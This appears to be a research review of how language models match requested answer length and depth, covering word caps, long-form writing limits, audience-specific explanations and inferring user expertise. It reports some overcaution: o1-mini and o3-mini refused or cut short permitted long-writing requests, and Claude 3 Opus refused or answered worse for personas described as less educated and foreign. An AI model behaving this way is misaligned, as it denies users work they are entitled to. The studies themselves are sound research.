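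With the 1,000-word cap, every model also wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as it did with no cap, even though its uncapped answers averaged fewer than 450 words, well within the limit. The models seem to treat a large cap as a hint about the length the user has in mind. People might do the same, since by Grice's maxim there would be little point in mentioning 1,000 words to someone expected to write 300. But a user who adds a generous cap just to be safe may get a longer answer than they would with no cap.

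### Why very long requests fall short

Models fall far short when asked for several thousand words, and the main cause is different from that of small counting errors. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked eight models for articles of up to 30,000 words and found that none could write much more than 2,000. In a public log of ChatGPT conversations, more than 1% of prompts asked for more than 2,000 words.

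Bai and colleagues suspected that the example answers models imitate in post-training limit how long their own answers can be. They trained GLM-4-9B separately on three versions of one set of examples, which left out answers longer than 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words respectively. The longest answers from the resulting models were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. The second and third versions differed by only about 2% of the original examples, so a small number of long answers had roughly doubled the maximum. Pretraining had included far longer documents, but the examples trained the model to end its answers much sooner. The end marker presumably became very likely around the lengths where the examples stopped, whatever length the user requested.

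Bai and colleagues got around the limit by having GPT-4o write long texts in parts. The model first planned the text, with a word count for each paragraph, and then wrote the paragraphs one at a time with the earlier ones as input. Each paragraph was short enough for it to manage, and the full text reached about 20,000 words. The researchers then trained models on 6,000 texts made this way, and those models could write more than 10,000 words in one go.

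The version of GLM-4-9B trained on long examples kept to long lengths better than the ordinary chat version, but did worse at short ones. On *LIFEBench*, it scored 33.7 at 8,192 words, compared with 1.6 for the chat version. At 16 words, it scored 35.6, compared with 52.6. The long examples seem to have made the model write more in general as well as raising its maximum length.

Some models also decline requests for very long answers. When asked for 8,192 words, o1-mini and o3-mini refused, or said the task was too long and wrote only part of it, in nearly half of their replies. The o3-mini model was probably capable of the task, since it fell short by an average of only 12% when asked for at least 8,192 words. When asked for exactly that many, it missed by an average of 66%. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's post-training had taught its models to turn down requests for very long answers.

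It is less clear whether models released in 2026 still fall short at such lengths. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan tested lengths only up to 1,000 words, and *Length Value Model* only up to 1,024 tokens. The evidence on requests for 8,000 words or more therefore comes from 2024 and 2025 and concerns models that newer ones have since replaced.

### Counting words and judging needs

A model that hit every length target would score 100 on LIFEBench, but it could still give the child, the nurse and the microbiologist the same 260 words about antibiotics when they didn't specify a length. A model that is worse at counting words might serve them better. If they wanted 80, 200 and 500 words and it wrote 95, 180 and 560, each would get roughly the right amount. Readers seldom notice an error of 10% or 20%, but they do notice an answer three times as long as they can use.

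Kimi K3 wrote 441 words on a contested question when it had no word limit and 48 when the limit was 50. It can evidently be brief when instructed to, so inability doesn't explain its long default answers.

A word cap also leaves the model to choose what to include. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan compared each answer with a professional debater's list of the main arguments for and against. All eight models included more of these arguments as the cap rose, but even at 1,000 words no model included more than 58.4% of them on average. At 50 words, each model had to choose which few to keep. A user who asks for "more detail" leaves the model to choose both how much to add and what to add.

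## Do models change the depth of an answer when told what the user wants?

When a user asks for "extensive detail" or says "I'm a nurse", there is no number to check the answer against, so evaluating it requires judging whether the model chose the right facts. Researchers have tried human raters, LLM judges, and counts of facts or unfamiliar words. The evidence that GPT-4o adapts unevenly to length and level of detail comes from an LLM judge alone and is weaker than the claim implies.

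### Supplying the missing context

Malaviya and colleagues started with 3,580 queries from five collections that researchers use to test language models. Most (2,500) came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. GPT-4o labelled each query by how much it left open, and could give a query several labels.

| Label | Example | Share of queries |
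|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" | 76.2% |
| Closed-ended | "What is the capital of France?" | 27.5% |
| Subjective | "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?" | 18.7% |
| Incomplete | "What is the best team in the league?" | 18.3% |
| Ambiguous | "What is a transformer?" | 1.9% |

A query is open-ended if it allows several detailed answers, and some of those answers might suit nearly everyone, so the 76% figure doesn't show that three quarters of the queries lacked something essential. The researchers also used three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to classify whether each query needed more context for a useful answer. All three classified 1,881 queries, or 53%, as needing it, which is probably a better estimate of how often the missing information matters.

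For those queries, the models wrote the missing context as follow-up questions, each with a set of possible answers. In the researchers' example, the follow-up questions for the antibiotics question cover the user's background in biology or medicine, the purpose of the question and the level of detail wanted, from a basic overview to in-depth biological mechanisms. The researchers kept only the follow-up questions that all three models rated as important, which left about nine per query. Then 251 people checked the contexts of 154 queries and, by majority vote, found about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

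Adding context changed which model the judges preferred. When neither the models nor the judges saw context, LLM judges chose Gemini 1.5 Flash's answer for 53% of queries and GPT-4o's for 39%. When the models and judges all saw the same context, the LLM judges chose GPT-4o's answer for 68% and Gemini's for 32%. Human judges, who compared answers to 100 queries, also switched, from favoring Gemini 49–40 to favoring GPT-4o 53–33. With context, judges also cited surface features such as style, tone and length as their reason 5 to 7 percentage points less often.

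GPT-4o evidently used the context better than the other model. But comparing two models can't show how well either one served the user, so the researchers also had GPT-4o's answers rated individually.

### Who the default answer suits

For these ratings, the researchers chose twelve contextual attributes and gave each four or five values. Expertise, for example, ranged from "complete beginner" to "expert". For each attribute, they used up to 1,000 queries where the attribute mattered but the wording didn't reveal it.

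GPT-4o answered every query without context. Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for each kind of user who might have asked. An answer to "What is distillation in machine learning?" would get five ratings for expertise, one for each level from beginner to expert.

The default responses lacked technical depth and suited users with a basic understanding better than experts. A microbiologist who asked GPT-4o the antibiotics question with no other context would probably have received an answer that was too basic. The responses were also rated as better suited to users from Western cultures, people with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults.

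To check Gemini's judgments, people rated 75 of the default responses, but only for age group, culture and income. Their ratings correlated moderately with Gemini's for age group (0.65) and culture (0.53), and weakly for income (0.28). The finding about expertise was not checked this way, although tests of GPT-4 with human readers are consistent with it.

### How evenly GPT-4o adapts

The researchers then told GPT-4o what the user wanted. Along with the query, it received a follow-up question and one of the possible answers, such as "How much detail do you prefer in the response?" and "Extensive detail". It wrote a separate response for every value of the attribute, and Gemini rated each response for the user who had asked for it. The researchers summarized the ratings for each query as a gap:

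gap = highest rating − lowest rating

In their example, the responses for the five levels of expertise score 5, 5, 3, 3 and 2, so the gap is 5 − 2 = 3. If all five scored 4, the gap would be 0, and GPT-4o would have served every level equally well.

Gaps were larger for length, level of detail, gender and age group than for most other attributes. Malaviya and colleagues concluded from this that GPT-4o's answers were often too simple or too wordy.

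The measure doesn't fully support that conclusion. A gap shows that some users got better answers than others, but not which users. A gap of 3 for length could come from a rambling reply to someone who wanted one sentence or from a thin reply to someone who wanted several paragraphs. The gap also doesn't measure overall quality, since five responses that all received a 2 would have a gap of 0.

A range also tends to grow with the number of ratings in it. Suppose GPT-4o served every user equally well, and the judge wavered between 4 and 5 as if flipping a coin each time. The gap would be 0 if all the ratings agreed and 1 otherwise. With k values, the ratings all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)^k, so:

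expected gap = 1 − 2 × (1/2)^k

This gives 0.5 for two values, 0.875 for four and 0.94 for five, so an attribute with more values would look harder to adapt to even if it wasn't.

In this study, the effect can't explain the results for length and level of detail, because each had four values and no attribute had fewer. Expertise and style had five, but the researchers didn't name them among the attributes with large gaps. The calculation does show that a gap of 1 means little, since an indecisive judge could produce one for most queries. Gaps of 3 or 4 are much harder to attribute to indecision.

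The rating scale is a bigger problem. To earn a 5, a response had to address the query and context with "thorough and useful information", while a 3 was for one "lacking thoroughness or depth". If a user chose "one sentence" and GPT-4o wrote one accurate sentence about antibiotics, a judge that took the scale literally might give it a 3 for lack of depth. The same judge might give a 5 to several good paragraphs written for someone who wanted several, even though both users got what they asked for. This error is especially likely for length and level of detail because both include a one-sentence option. The judge was told to consider the context, so it may have allowed for this, but there are no human ratings to confirm that. For length, counting sentences would have shown whether GPT-4o had complied.

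The analysis also used different queries for different attributes, which may explain some of the differences between them. It covers only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, with one LLM judge, and no one appears to have repeated it on a newer model. It gives reason to suspect that GPT-4o adapted poorly to requests for length and detail, but two studies of explanations written for named audiences offer firmer evidence about depth.

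### Explanations for three levels of schooling

*ELI-Why* tested whether readers could recognize the audience GPT-4 was writing for. GPT-4 generated its 13,392 questions, such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?", and people filtered them. The researchers then asked the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to answer them for adults with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. The graduate prompt described a reader with a PhD in the subject who might use the explanation to check facts or teach a class. Every prompt asked for a "concise" explanation, which may have limited the graduate answers most.

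For 400 of the questions, people recruited online took the role of an educator and chose the level each explanation seemed to suit, without knowing its intended level. Three people judged each explanation, and the majority choice matched the intended level about half the time, compared with a third for random guessing. Readers judged most explanations to be high-school level, whichever audience GPT-4 was writing for.

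To test how well readers could tell the levels apart, two of the researchers searched the web for explanations of 40 questions at each level. They took graduate explanations from research papers and elementary ones from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers. Readers matched 79% of these to the right level. The comparison favors the web explanations, because the researchers could choose texts already written for each audience, while GPT-4 had one attempt. Still, it shows that readers could usually tell the levels apart when the texts differed, so poor judgment by readers doesn't fully explain their confusion over GPT-4's explanations.

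Some of the mismatches show that an explanation's vocabulary and depth can be at different levels. GPT-4's graduate explanation of sweating mentioned the hypothalamus, evaporative cooling and homeostasis, but readers placed it at high-school level. One of them noted the advanced words but found too little detail for graduate school. Conversely, readers took an explanation of why the brain is folded for a graduate one, though it was meant for high school. It used the terms "sulci" and "gyri" and compared the folds to circuits on a computer chip.

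The researchers also measured the explanations for the full set of questions. These are GPT-4's averages, including those for a prompt that gave no level:

| Measure | Elementary | High school | Graduate | No level given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Estimated reading time (seconds) | 6.4 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 7.8 |
| Words outside the 2,000 most common | 43% | 49% | 55% | 50% |
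| Flesch reading ease (higher is easier) | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 41.0 |

The reading times assume a fixed time per character, so they are another measure of length. By that measure, the graduate explanations were 2.2 times as long as the elementary ones. The share of less common words rose by only 12 percentage points. The share of explanations that described how something happens, rather than what purpose it serves, rose from 55% to 64%.

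GPT-4 made its explanations harder to read as the level rose, but it started too high. The average elementary explanation scored at a 10th- to 12th-grade level on the reading-ease formula, which uses the length of words and sentences, while the intended reader had covered material only up to about 4th grade. Such formulas are crude, and Panigrahi and August avoided relying on this one because earlier studies had found it unreliable. Still, a gap of six or more school years is hard to dismiss.

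When the user gave no level, GPT-4's default explanations resembled its high-school ones in vocabulary but were closer in length to its elementary ones. They took 7.8 seconds to read, compared with 6.4 for the elementary version and 10.6 for the high-school version. The paper nonetheless describes the default explanations as resembling the high-school ones on every measure.

Three smaller open models also wrote more for higher levels. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, wrote graduate explanations that took 52% longer to read than its elementary ones, but their average reading-ease score was only slightly lower, at 31.0 compared with 34.4.

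The human readers may also have used length as a clue. Of all the measures, estimated reading time was the most closely related to the level they chose, with a correlation ratio of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for the share of less common words. Some of this relationship would be expected if GPT-4's longer explanations really were more advanced, but readers who equated length with depth would produce the same pattern.

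The researchers suspect that some questions led GPT-4 to give simple answers regardless of the audience it was told to address. They found that questions whose high-school or graduate explanations had seemed elementary to readers were more similar than other questions to those on Explain Like I'm Five. If GPT-4's training data mostly answered a question in simple terms, the model may have done the same even for a reader with a PhD. The similarity alone doesn't prove that this was the cause.

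### Whether readers learned anything

A reader may recognize an explanation as graduate-level and still learn nothing from it. The researchers therefore ran a second study in which adults judged explanations for themselves. It used 40 questions and only the GPT-4 explanations that readers in the first study had placed at the intended level. The participants had either an elementary or high-school education, or a graduate degree in physics or psychology.

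Each participant first saw an explanation at a randomly chosen level. If it contained nothing new to them, they got the next level up. If it contained something new that they couldn't connect to what they already knew, they got the next level down. An explanation counted as informative only if it contained something new that they could connect to what they knew.

GPT-4 did worst with the physics graduates, who found an explanation informative and at graduate level for only 19% of the questions. The explanations from the web did better in every group and were, on average, about 20% more likely to be informative. One psychology graduate read a long graduate-level account of sleep, which covered muscle repair, the removal of waste from the brain and the strengthening of memories, and reported having heard it all many times before.

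The web explanations answered the same 40 everyday questions, so the choice of questions can't account for their advantage. Such questions do leave a specialist little to learn, and a psychology graduate might already know any reasonable account of why people sleep. GPT-4 did better for adults with an elementary education, but this is weak evidence of how well it would serve children.

### Five versions of one answer

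The human ratings in *ELI-Why* are for a model from 2023. Panigrahi and August tested newer ones, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 98 scientific questions written by experts, each with an expert's report that answered it. They used a single prompt to have the model turn the report into five versions, for a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. Each version was supposed to be longer than the one before, with more facts and a higher share of jargon.

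The table shows the percentage of the 98 questions for which each measure rose at all four steps. The last column shows the percentage for which all three measures did.

| Model | Jargon | Facts | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% |
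| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% | 6% |

The paper's summary reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched on, changed jargon in the right direction 46% of the time and information 33% of the time. These results are better than they sound, because a question counts as a success only if all five versions of the answer are in the right order. Five versions can be arranged in 120 orders, so a model that ordered them at random would succeed on fewer than 1% of questions. The paper calls one result of 51% close to chance, but that comparison is valid only for a single step, where a random change would be right half the time.

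Here are the results for single steps, again as percentages of questions:

| Step | GPT-5.1, jargon | GPT-5.1, facts | Claude with reasoning, jargon | Claude with reasoning, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College student to junior PhD student | 95% | 82% | 99% | 78% |
| Junior to senior PhD student | 54% | 84% | 89% | 80% |
| Senior PhD student to postdoctoral researcher | 55% | 71% | 78% | 76% |
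| Postdoctoral to senior researcher | 28% | 78% | 77% | 77% |

Claude added facts at roughly 77% of steps. If the steps were independent, it would add facts at all four for about 0.77⁴ = 35% of questions, close to the 33% it achieved. Both models therefore usually gave a more expert reader more facts. Jargon increased less consistently. GPT-5.1 almost always used more of it for junior PhD students than for college students, but at the last step it usually used less for senior researchers than for postdoctoral researchers.

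Some of these errors may be harmless. A postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher are both experts, and it isn't obvious that the senior one needs more facts or harder words. Any increase, however small, counted as a success, and the researchers don't know how large a difference a reader would notice. The models had to work from the report alone, which limited how many facts they could add for the most expert readers.

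To check whether the audiences were too similar, Panigrahi and August repeated the test with a child, a teenager, a college student, a graduate student and an expert. Claude with reasoning now got jargon in the right order for 80% of questions, up from 46%, but facts for only 41%, up from 33%. GPT-5.1 improved from 5% to 18% on jargon and from 32% to 51% on facts. The similarity of the first audiences therefore explains much of Claude's trouble with jargon, but most of its trouble with facts remained. The questions suited this test less well, because few children would ask about topics such as optomechanical cooling. In a third test, with 459 questions and model-written reports, GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than in the first test on jargon (2%) and facts (26%), while length still rose at every step for nearly all questions.

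In one pair of Claude's versions, the answer got longer without getting deeper. The version for senior PhD students used the term "meta-reason" without explaining it. The version for postdoctoral researchers, who should need less help, explained the idea in simple language, the way one would for a beginner. This made the text longer but reduced both the jargon and the number of facts.

The test may also make the models look better at adjusting their answers than they usually are. The model wrote all five versions in response to one prompt, so it could compare each new version with the earlier ones. Someone who says "I'm a postdoc" in an ordinary chat gets a single answer, and the model has no other version to compare it with.

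### What people noticed when they could choose

Panigrahi and August gave 16 participants a slider that offered five such versions of each answer. Each participant also used an ordinary chat for comparison, spending 15 minutes with each interface. GPT-5 mini wrote the answers in both.

Thirteen of the 16 participants found the complexity of the ordinary chat's answers inconsistent, with too much or too little information or jargon at times. Thirteen also valued being able to choose a level. One participant said that they kept rewording their requests because the chatbot seemed to judge their understanding differently from how they did, and that the slider was a quicker fix.

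But ten wanted the levels to be more distinct, and six could see little difference between levels 1 and 2 or between 4 and 5. The measurements are consistent with this for levels 4 and 5, since GPT-5 mini increased jargon between them only 60% of the time. It did so 88% of the time between levels 1 and 2, so some increases may have been too small to notice. GPT-5 mini was among the weaker models in the main test, so the study is better evidence of a slider's appeal than of how well the best models would write answers for each level.

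### Is "more depth" just "more words"?

Models usually add facts as well as length when they write for a more expert reader, but the increase in length is the most reliable change. Across the five models, length rose at all four steps for 77% to 100% of questions, while the number of facts did so for 14% to 43%.

Some of that difference may come from the measurements. A program counted characters exactly, while GPT-4.1 had to find and count the facts and could easily be off by a few. Such errors would put versions with nearly equal counts in the wrong order. They can't explain the jargon results, because a program compared each word with a fixed list.

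In their rewriting tests, Chang and colleagues also measured side effects across four properties (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length). They divided the size of the unrequested change by the size of the total change. Suppose a user asks only for a harder text, and the model makes it 0.3 units harder but also 0.3 units more formal. The total change is the diagonal of a square with sides of 0.3, or about 0.42, so the score for side effects is 0.3 / 0.42, or about 0.71. Llama 3.3 70B had a median score of 0.718, so its unrequested changes were typically about as large as its requested ones.

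Larger and newer models, up to GPT-4.1 and Qwen3, came closer to the amount of change the user wanted, but their side effects were hardly smaller. More detailed prompts also helped Llama 3.1 8B change a text by the right amount, but the side effects remained large. A user who asks for more depth may therefore also get an answer that is longer and more formal than they wanted.

The clearest way to separate depth from length would be to fix the word count and see whether the content still changed to suit the reader. Fichtel, Prange and Wachsmuth (2026) came close in *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation*. They told four small open models to explain topics in at most 200 words to groups such as philosophers and game developers. Some prompts named only the group. Others also listed traits that the researchers had found in the group's own writing,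 such as including code snippets or understanding game development.

They compared these prompts with activation steering, which adds numbers representing the same traits to the model's internal state while it writes. Steering produced explanations that fitted the groups significantly better than prompting did, with some trade-off between fit and factual accuracy. Nine experts in biology, philosophy and game development also assessed the explanations. Since the word limit was the same throughout, the models could evidently fit the reader better without writing more, but telling them about the reader was not enough to make them do so. The largest of the four models had 32 billion parameters, so the leading models may respond better to a prompt alone.

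## Do models work out the right depth from clues about the user?

When a user doesn't say how much depth they want, a model can ask or look for clues in their wording, what they mention about themselves and earlier chats. Researchers have tested each of these approaches, though few have measured depth directly.

### Clues in the wording

Gobara, Kamigaito and Watanabe, in *Do LLMs Implicitly Determine the Suitable Text Difficulty for Users?*, tested whether models give harder-to-read answers to harder-to-read questions. They gave 1,000 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other, to GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models from 2023. They scored the difficulty of each question and answer with readability formulas. The chat models' answers were harder to read when the questions were, even though the prompt didn't mention difficulty. For some models, this link was stronger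 than in the answers people had written. The length of the answers had little relation to the length of the questions.

Some of the link between the difficulty of questions and answers would appear even if models didn't adapt to the reader. A question about memory allocation contains technical words, and so does almost any answer to it. The researchers use the difficulty of a question's text to estimate how much the asker understands, but a beginner can paste in an error message full of terms they don't know.

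Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, studied convergence, the human habit of drifting towards the other speaker's style. They took conversations from film scripts, radio interviews and a collection of everyday dialogues, and had 16 versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 write one speaker's lines from the sixth turn on. They scored how well the length of each reply matched the message before it:

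similarity = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

Here a and b are the two lengths. A 30-word reply to a 10-word message scores 1 − 20/40 = 0.5, and a 10-word reply scores 1. The models matched the length of the previous message significantly better than randomly chosen lines did in 39 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, and significantly better than the original human replies did in 30. Versions trained to follow instructions generally matched length less closely than versions with only pretraining.

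Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, found much weaker adjustment. They asked four models, including GPT-5, to complete Reddit posts and YouTube captions from communities of lower and higher socioeconomic status, given the first 25 words of each. Across 94 features of style, the models reproduced the differences between the groups only slightly, but often exaggerated them when the prompt named the group. On Reddit, GPT-5 and Gemma 3 wrote about twice as much as the original posters, for both groups. Mistral and Qwen models tended to write more for the higher-status group, whose real posts were shorter (about 135 tokens on average, compared with 159).

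The two groups' own writing differed little, however. One readability formula placed the average Reddit post at a school grade of 7.0 for the lower-status group and 7.2 for the higher-status group, which leaves little for a model to detect in 25 words.

The three studies reach different results largely because they measured different things. Gobara and colleagues checked whether answers fell in the same order of difficulty as the questions, which can happen even if every answer is too hard. Blevins and colleagues checked whether neighboring turns were about the same length. Turns in their conversations averaged between 11 and 48 words, so a reply of similar length was usually natural, but a ten-word question about antibiotics may need a 500-word answer. Bassignana and colleagues tested whether a model could write like a member of a group, but a user from that group would want an answer rather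 than an imitation. A model could do well on all three tests and still leave out facts the user needed.

### What models tell self-described experts

A user who mentions their job gives a stronger clue, but the model still has to decide what the job implies. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues tested this with advice on quitting smoking in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026). They wrote twelve personas, which were short self-descriptions, one for each combination of four ages (16, 21, 40 and 68) and three levels of expertise. One 40-year-old was an office manager with no medical background, and another was a lung specialist who smoked in secret.

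The researchers added each persona to the start of four questions, such as "How do I quit smoking?", and asked six models each question five times. A program then searched the answers for seven categories of key facts: nicotine replacement, prescription medicines, behavioral therapy, withdrawal symptoms, health risks, telephone quit lines and stopping abruptly.

Five of the six models gave experts fewer of these facts than they gave novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered an average of 4.17 categories for novices and 2.74 for experts. Claude Haiku 4.5's average fell from 4.42 to 3.44, and Grok 4.3's from 6.30 to 5.78. The drop was 0.53 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.34 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But GPT-5.5 averaged 4.72 for novices and 4.92 for experts. It also wrote 45% more for experts (562 words against 388), so most of the extra text must have gone to something other than new categories.

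Yousefi and colleagues suggest that the models take a claim of expertise to mean that the user already knows the basics. Leaving out the basics could then be the right choice under Grice's maxim. All four expert personas said they knew the subject, and the retired pharmacist mentioned nicotine replacement and cessation drugs. But the researchers point out that a lung specialist may know that a medicine exists without having considered taking it. When the specialist asked how to quit, one of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers discussed the shame felt by healthcare workers who smoke and covered only two of the seven categories.

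The count covers only basic facts, so it can't show whether the answers given to experts were shallower overall. An explanation of how to combine two treatments would score no higher than a mention of each. The researchers considered whether experts had received the same facts in denser wording, but they think this unlikely for the two Claude models, whose answers to experts were no longer than those to novices. An answer of the same length could still contain advanced points that the program didn't look for, and nobody checked its scores against human readings.

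The personas differed in more than expertise. The 40-year-old novice had smoked a pack a day for 15 years, while the specialist had hidden the habit, and each expert had a different occupation or source of knowledge. Yousefi and colleagues therefore don't attribute the gap to expertise alone. A cleaner test would keep the smoking history the same and change only what the person knows.

GPT-5.5 also covered fewer categories for the teenagers than for the 40-year-olds (4.40 versus 5.08), and it named prescription medicines in 22% of its answers to teenagers but 88% of those to 40-year-olds. Some of this difference may be appropriate, because US guidance does not recommend these medicines for minors. But a model could still name them and explain why they aren't a first choice at 16.

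### What happened when a prompt required the basics

Yousefi and colleagues then added a system prompt that set a "factual floor". It told the models to give every user the same core facts where relevant, including the names of medicines, and not to shorten an answer because someone seemed young or non-expert. The models could still adapt their tone, vocabulary and examples.

The table shows the average number of fact categories and words per answer. The fact counts leave out a question about quitting during pregnancy, for which the prompt included an instruction not to recommend medicines.

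| Model | Facts before | Facts with prompt | Words before | Words with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.10 | 4.66 | 194 | 248 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.71 | 5.08 | 199 | 350 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.01 | 5.14 | 1,117 | 456 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.41 | 5.77 | 1,123 | 597 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.86 | 6.05 | 453 | 347 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.14 | 5.53 | 622 | 296 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 31% more categories in about half as many words, so it had not needed its original length to cover the basics. The Claude models, which had been brief, needed more words to add the missing facts. Grok 4.3 included fewer facts, mainly because it almost stopped mentioning abrupt quitting. The researchers attribute that change to the prompt's ban on methods without good evidence. Grok 4.3 also mentioned health risks less often, although the prompt asked for them.

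Some of the rise in scores was to be expected, because the prompt called for five of the seven categories that the program counted. The gap between novices and experts is a fairer measure, and it narrowed in three of the five models that had a gap. With the prompt, models also named prescription medicines to teenagers and adults at much more similar rates. Yousefi and colleagues warn that this isn't necessarily an improvement, and that a better floor would take age into account.

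### Worse answers for users described as less educated

An earlier study found that some models gave worse answers to people with less education. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies in front of multiple-choice questions. In one experiment, the biographies differed only in education and country. These are the percentages of 1,000 science questions that each model answered correctly, with refusals counting against it:

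| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude 3 Opus did slightly worse for the less educated American and much worse for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Llama 3 8B did worse with any biography than with none. It did better for the less educated American than for the more educated one, so education doesn't explain its errors.

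Across all the experiments, Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no biography. It declined to tell a man from a Russian village when ovulation usually occurs, partly because the question had nothing to do with his interests in fishing and old cars, even though it had answered the same question correctly for others.

In some replies, the model seems to have played the person in the biography rather than misjudged what the user could follow. It told one user that "Biology wasn't exactly a priority subject for us country folk." Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect, and that people rarely introduce themselves this way before asking a question.

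Multiple-choice accuracy is also a poor measure of depth, but it helps separate acceptable from unacceptable adaptation. A less educated user may need simpler words and fewer technical details, but not a wrong answer or a refusal. Leaving the basics out of an expert's answer is easier to defend. The study's models date from 2023 and 2024, so its figures don't show how Anthropic's or OpenAI's current models treat such users.

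### Estimating expertise from typing

Users seem to have a worse experience when a chatbot answers below their level of expertise, especially on complex tasks. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in 25,000 real conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The chatbot answered at a proficient or expert level in 77% of the conversations, and these answers were associated with a better experience whatever the user's own level.

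Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, tried to estimate a user's expertise separately for each question, because the same person can be an expert on one topic and a beginner on another. They recruited 40 people, mostly university students, with backgrounds in chemistry, computer science or business. Each participant did tasks in all three fields with a chatbot and rated their own expertise for every query from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert), which produced 1,270 rated queries.

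ExPerT gives GPT-4.1 the text of a query and a summary of how the user typed it. For each word, the summary contains the average and variation of five timings, such as how long the user held each key and paused between keys, along with the number of backspaces and the typing speed. The idea is that someone who knows a term tends to type it quickly and steadily. The prompt also includes ten other queries from the same person, each with the person's rating of their own expertise. GPT-4.1 then predicts the person's expertise level for the new query.

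ExPerT's predictions differed from the users' own ratings by an average of 0.40 points, compared with 0.49 from text alone and 0.79 from typing data alone. Combining the two helped when the wording was misleading. For example, one expert asked for "everything" about two methods of scheduling computer tasks, which looked like a beginner's request from the text alone. But the expert typed the technical terms steadily, which led ExPerT to the right prediction.

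The paper's headline result is a 65.7% lower error than the best competing method, which had an average error of 1.16. That is a weak standard. Novices wrote 651 of the 1,270 queries, and the other four levels had 245, 209, 120 and 45. A program that always guessed "novice" would therefore have had an average error of:

(245 × 1 + 209 × 2 + 120 × 3 + 45 × 4) / 1,270 ≈ 0.95

ExPerT comfortably beat that guess, but most of the improvement didn't depend on the typing data, which lowered the error only from 0.49 to 0.40. Much of it probably came from the ten rated examples, which can reveal what field a person studies. The predictions got worse when the examples came from other people, so a new user would have to rate themselves several times before the system worked at its best. Tiredness or an unfamiliar keyboard could also change how they type.

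Park and colleagues also tested whether adapting to expertise made people more satisfied. In the main study, average satisfaction ratings rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5, but the model had been given users' ratings of their own expertise, so this doesn't show that the predictions were useful. A follow-up tested the predictions with 16 returning participants and a newer OpenAI model. The participants rated three answers to each of 522 earlier queries: one written without any expertise level, one for the level they had reported and one for the level ExPerT had predicted.

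| Self-rated level | Queries | No level given | Reported level | Predicted level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 291 | 3.60 | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Beginner | 72 | 3.49 | 4.15 | 3.96 |
| Intermediate | 90 | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Proficient | 44 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 3.91 |
| Expert | 25 | 3.52 | 4.28 | 4.12 |

Answers written for a predicted expertise level had an overall average rating of 3.98, almost as high as the 4.01 for reported levels and above the 3.59 for answers written without a level. Intermediate users gained least, perhaps because the model's default answers were already written for people at about their level. The expert row is based on only 25 queries. The prompts changed detail, terminology and conceptual complexity together, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from detail.

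### Asking the user

A model that can't infer what a user wants can ask. *PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 21 models on ten sets of questions, from mathematics to social situations. Another model played a user with hidden preferences about the answers, such as how much jargon to use or whether to include analogies. It answered the tested model's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. LLM judges scored how well each final answer fitted the hidden preferences.

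Each model answered under three conditions: without any information about the user, after it had a chance to ask, and with the full list of preferences. The researchers then calculated how much of the possible improvement the model had achieved by asking:

score = 100 × (fit after asking − fit without information) / (fit with full list − fit without information)

Suppose a model's answers score 3 without information and 4 with the full list. If they score 3.2 after the model asks questions, the result is 20. If they score 2.9, the result is −10, and the model would have done better not to ask.

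The result was negative for 61 of the 210 combinations of model and question set, or 29%. Each result is an average over many answers, so the share of individual answers that got worse may differ. The best combination scored 40.3, less than half of the possible improvement. The models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, although they were instructed to find out what the user wanted and had up to five turns to do it.

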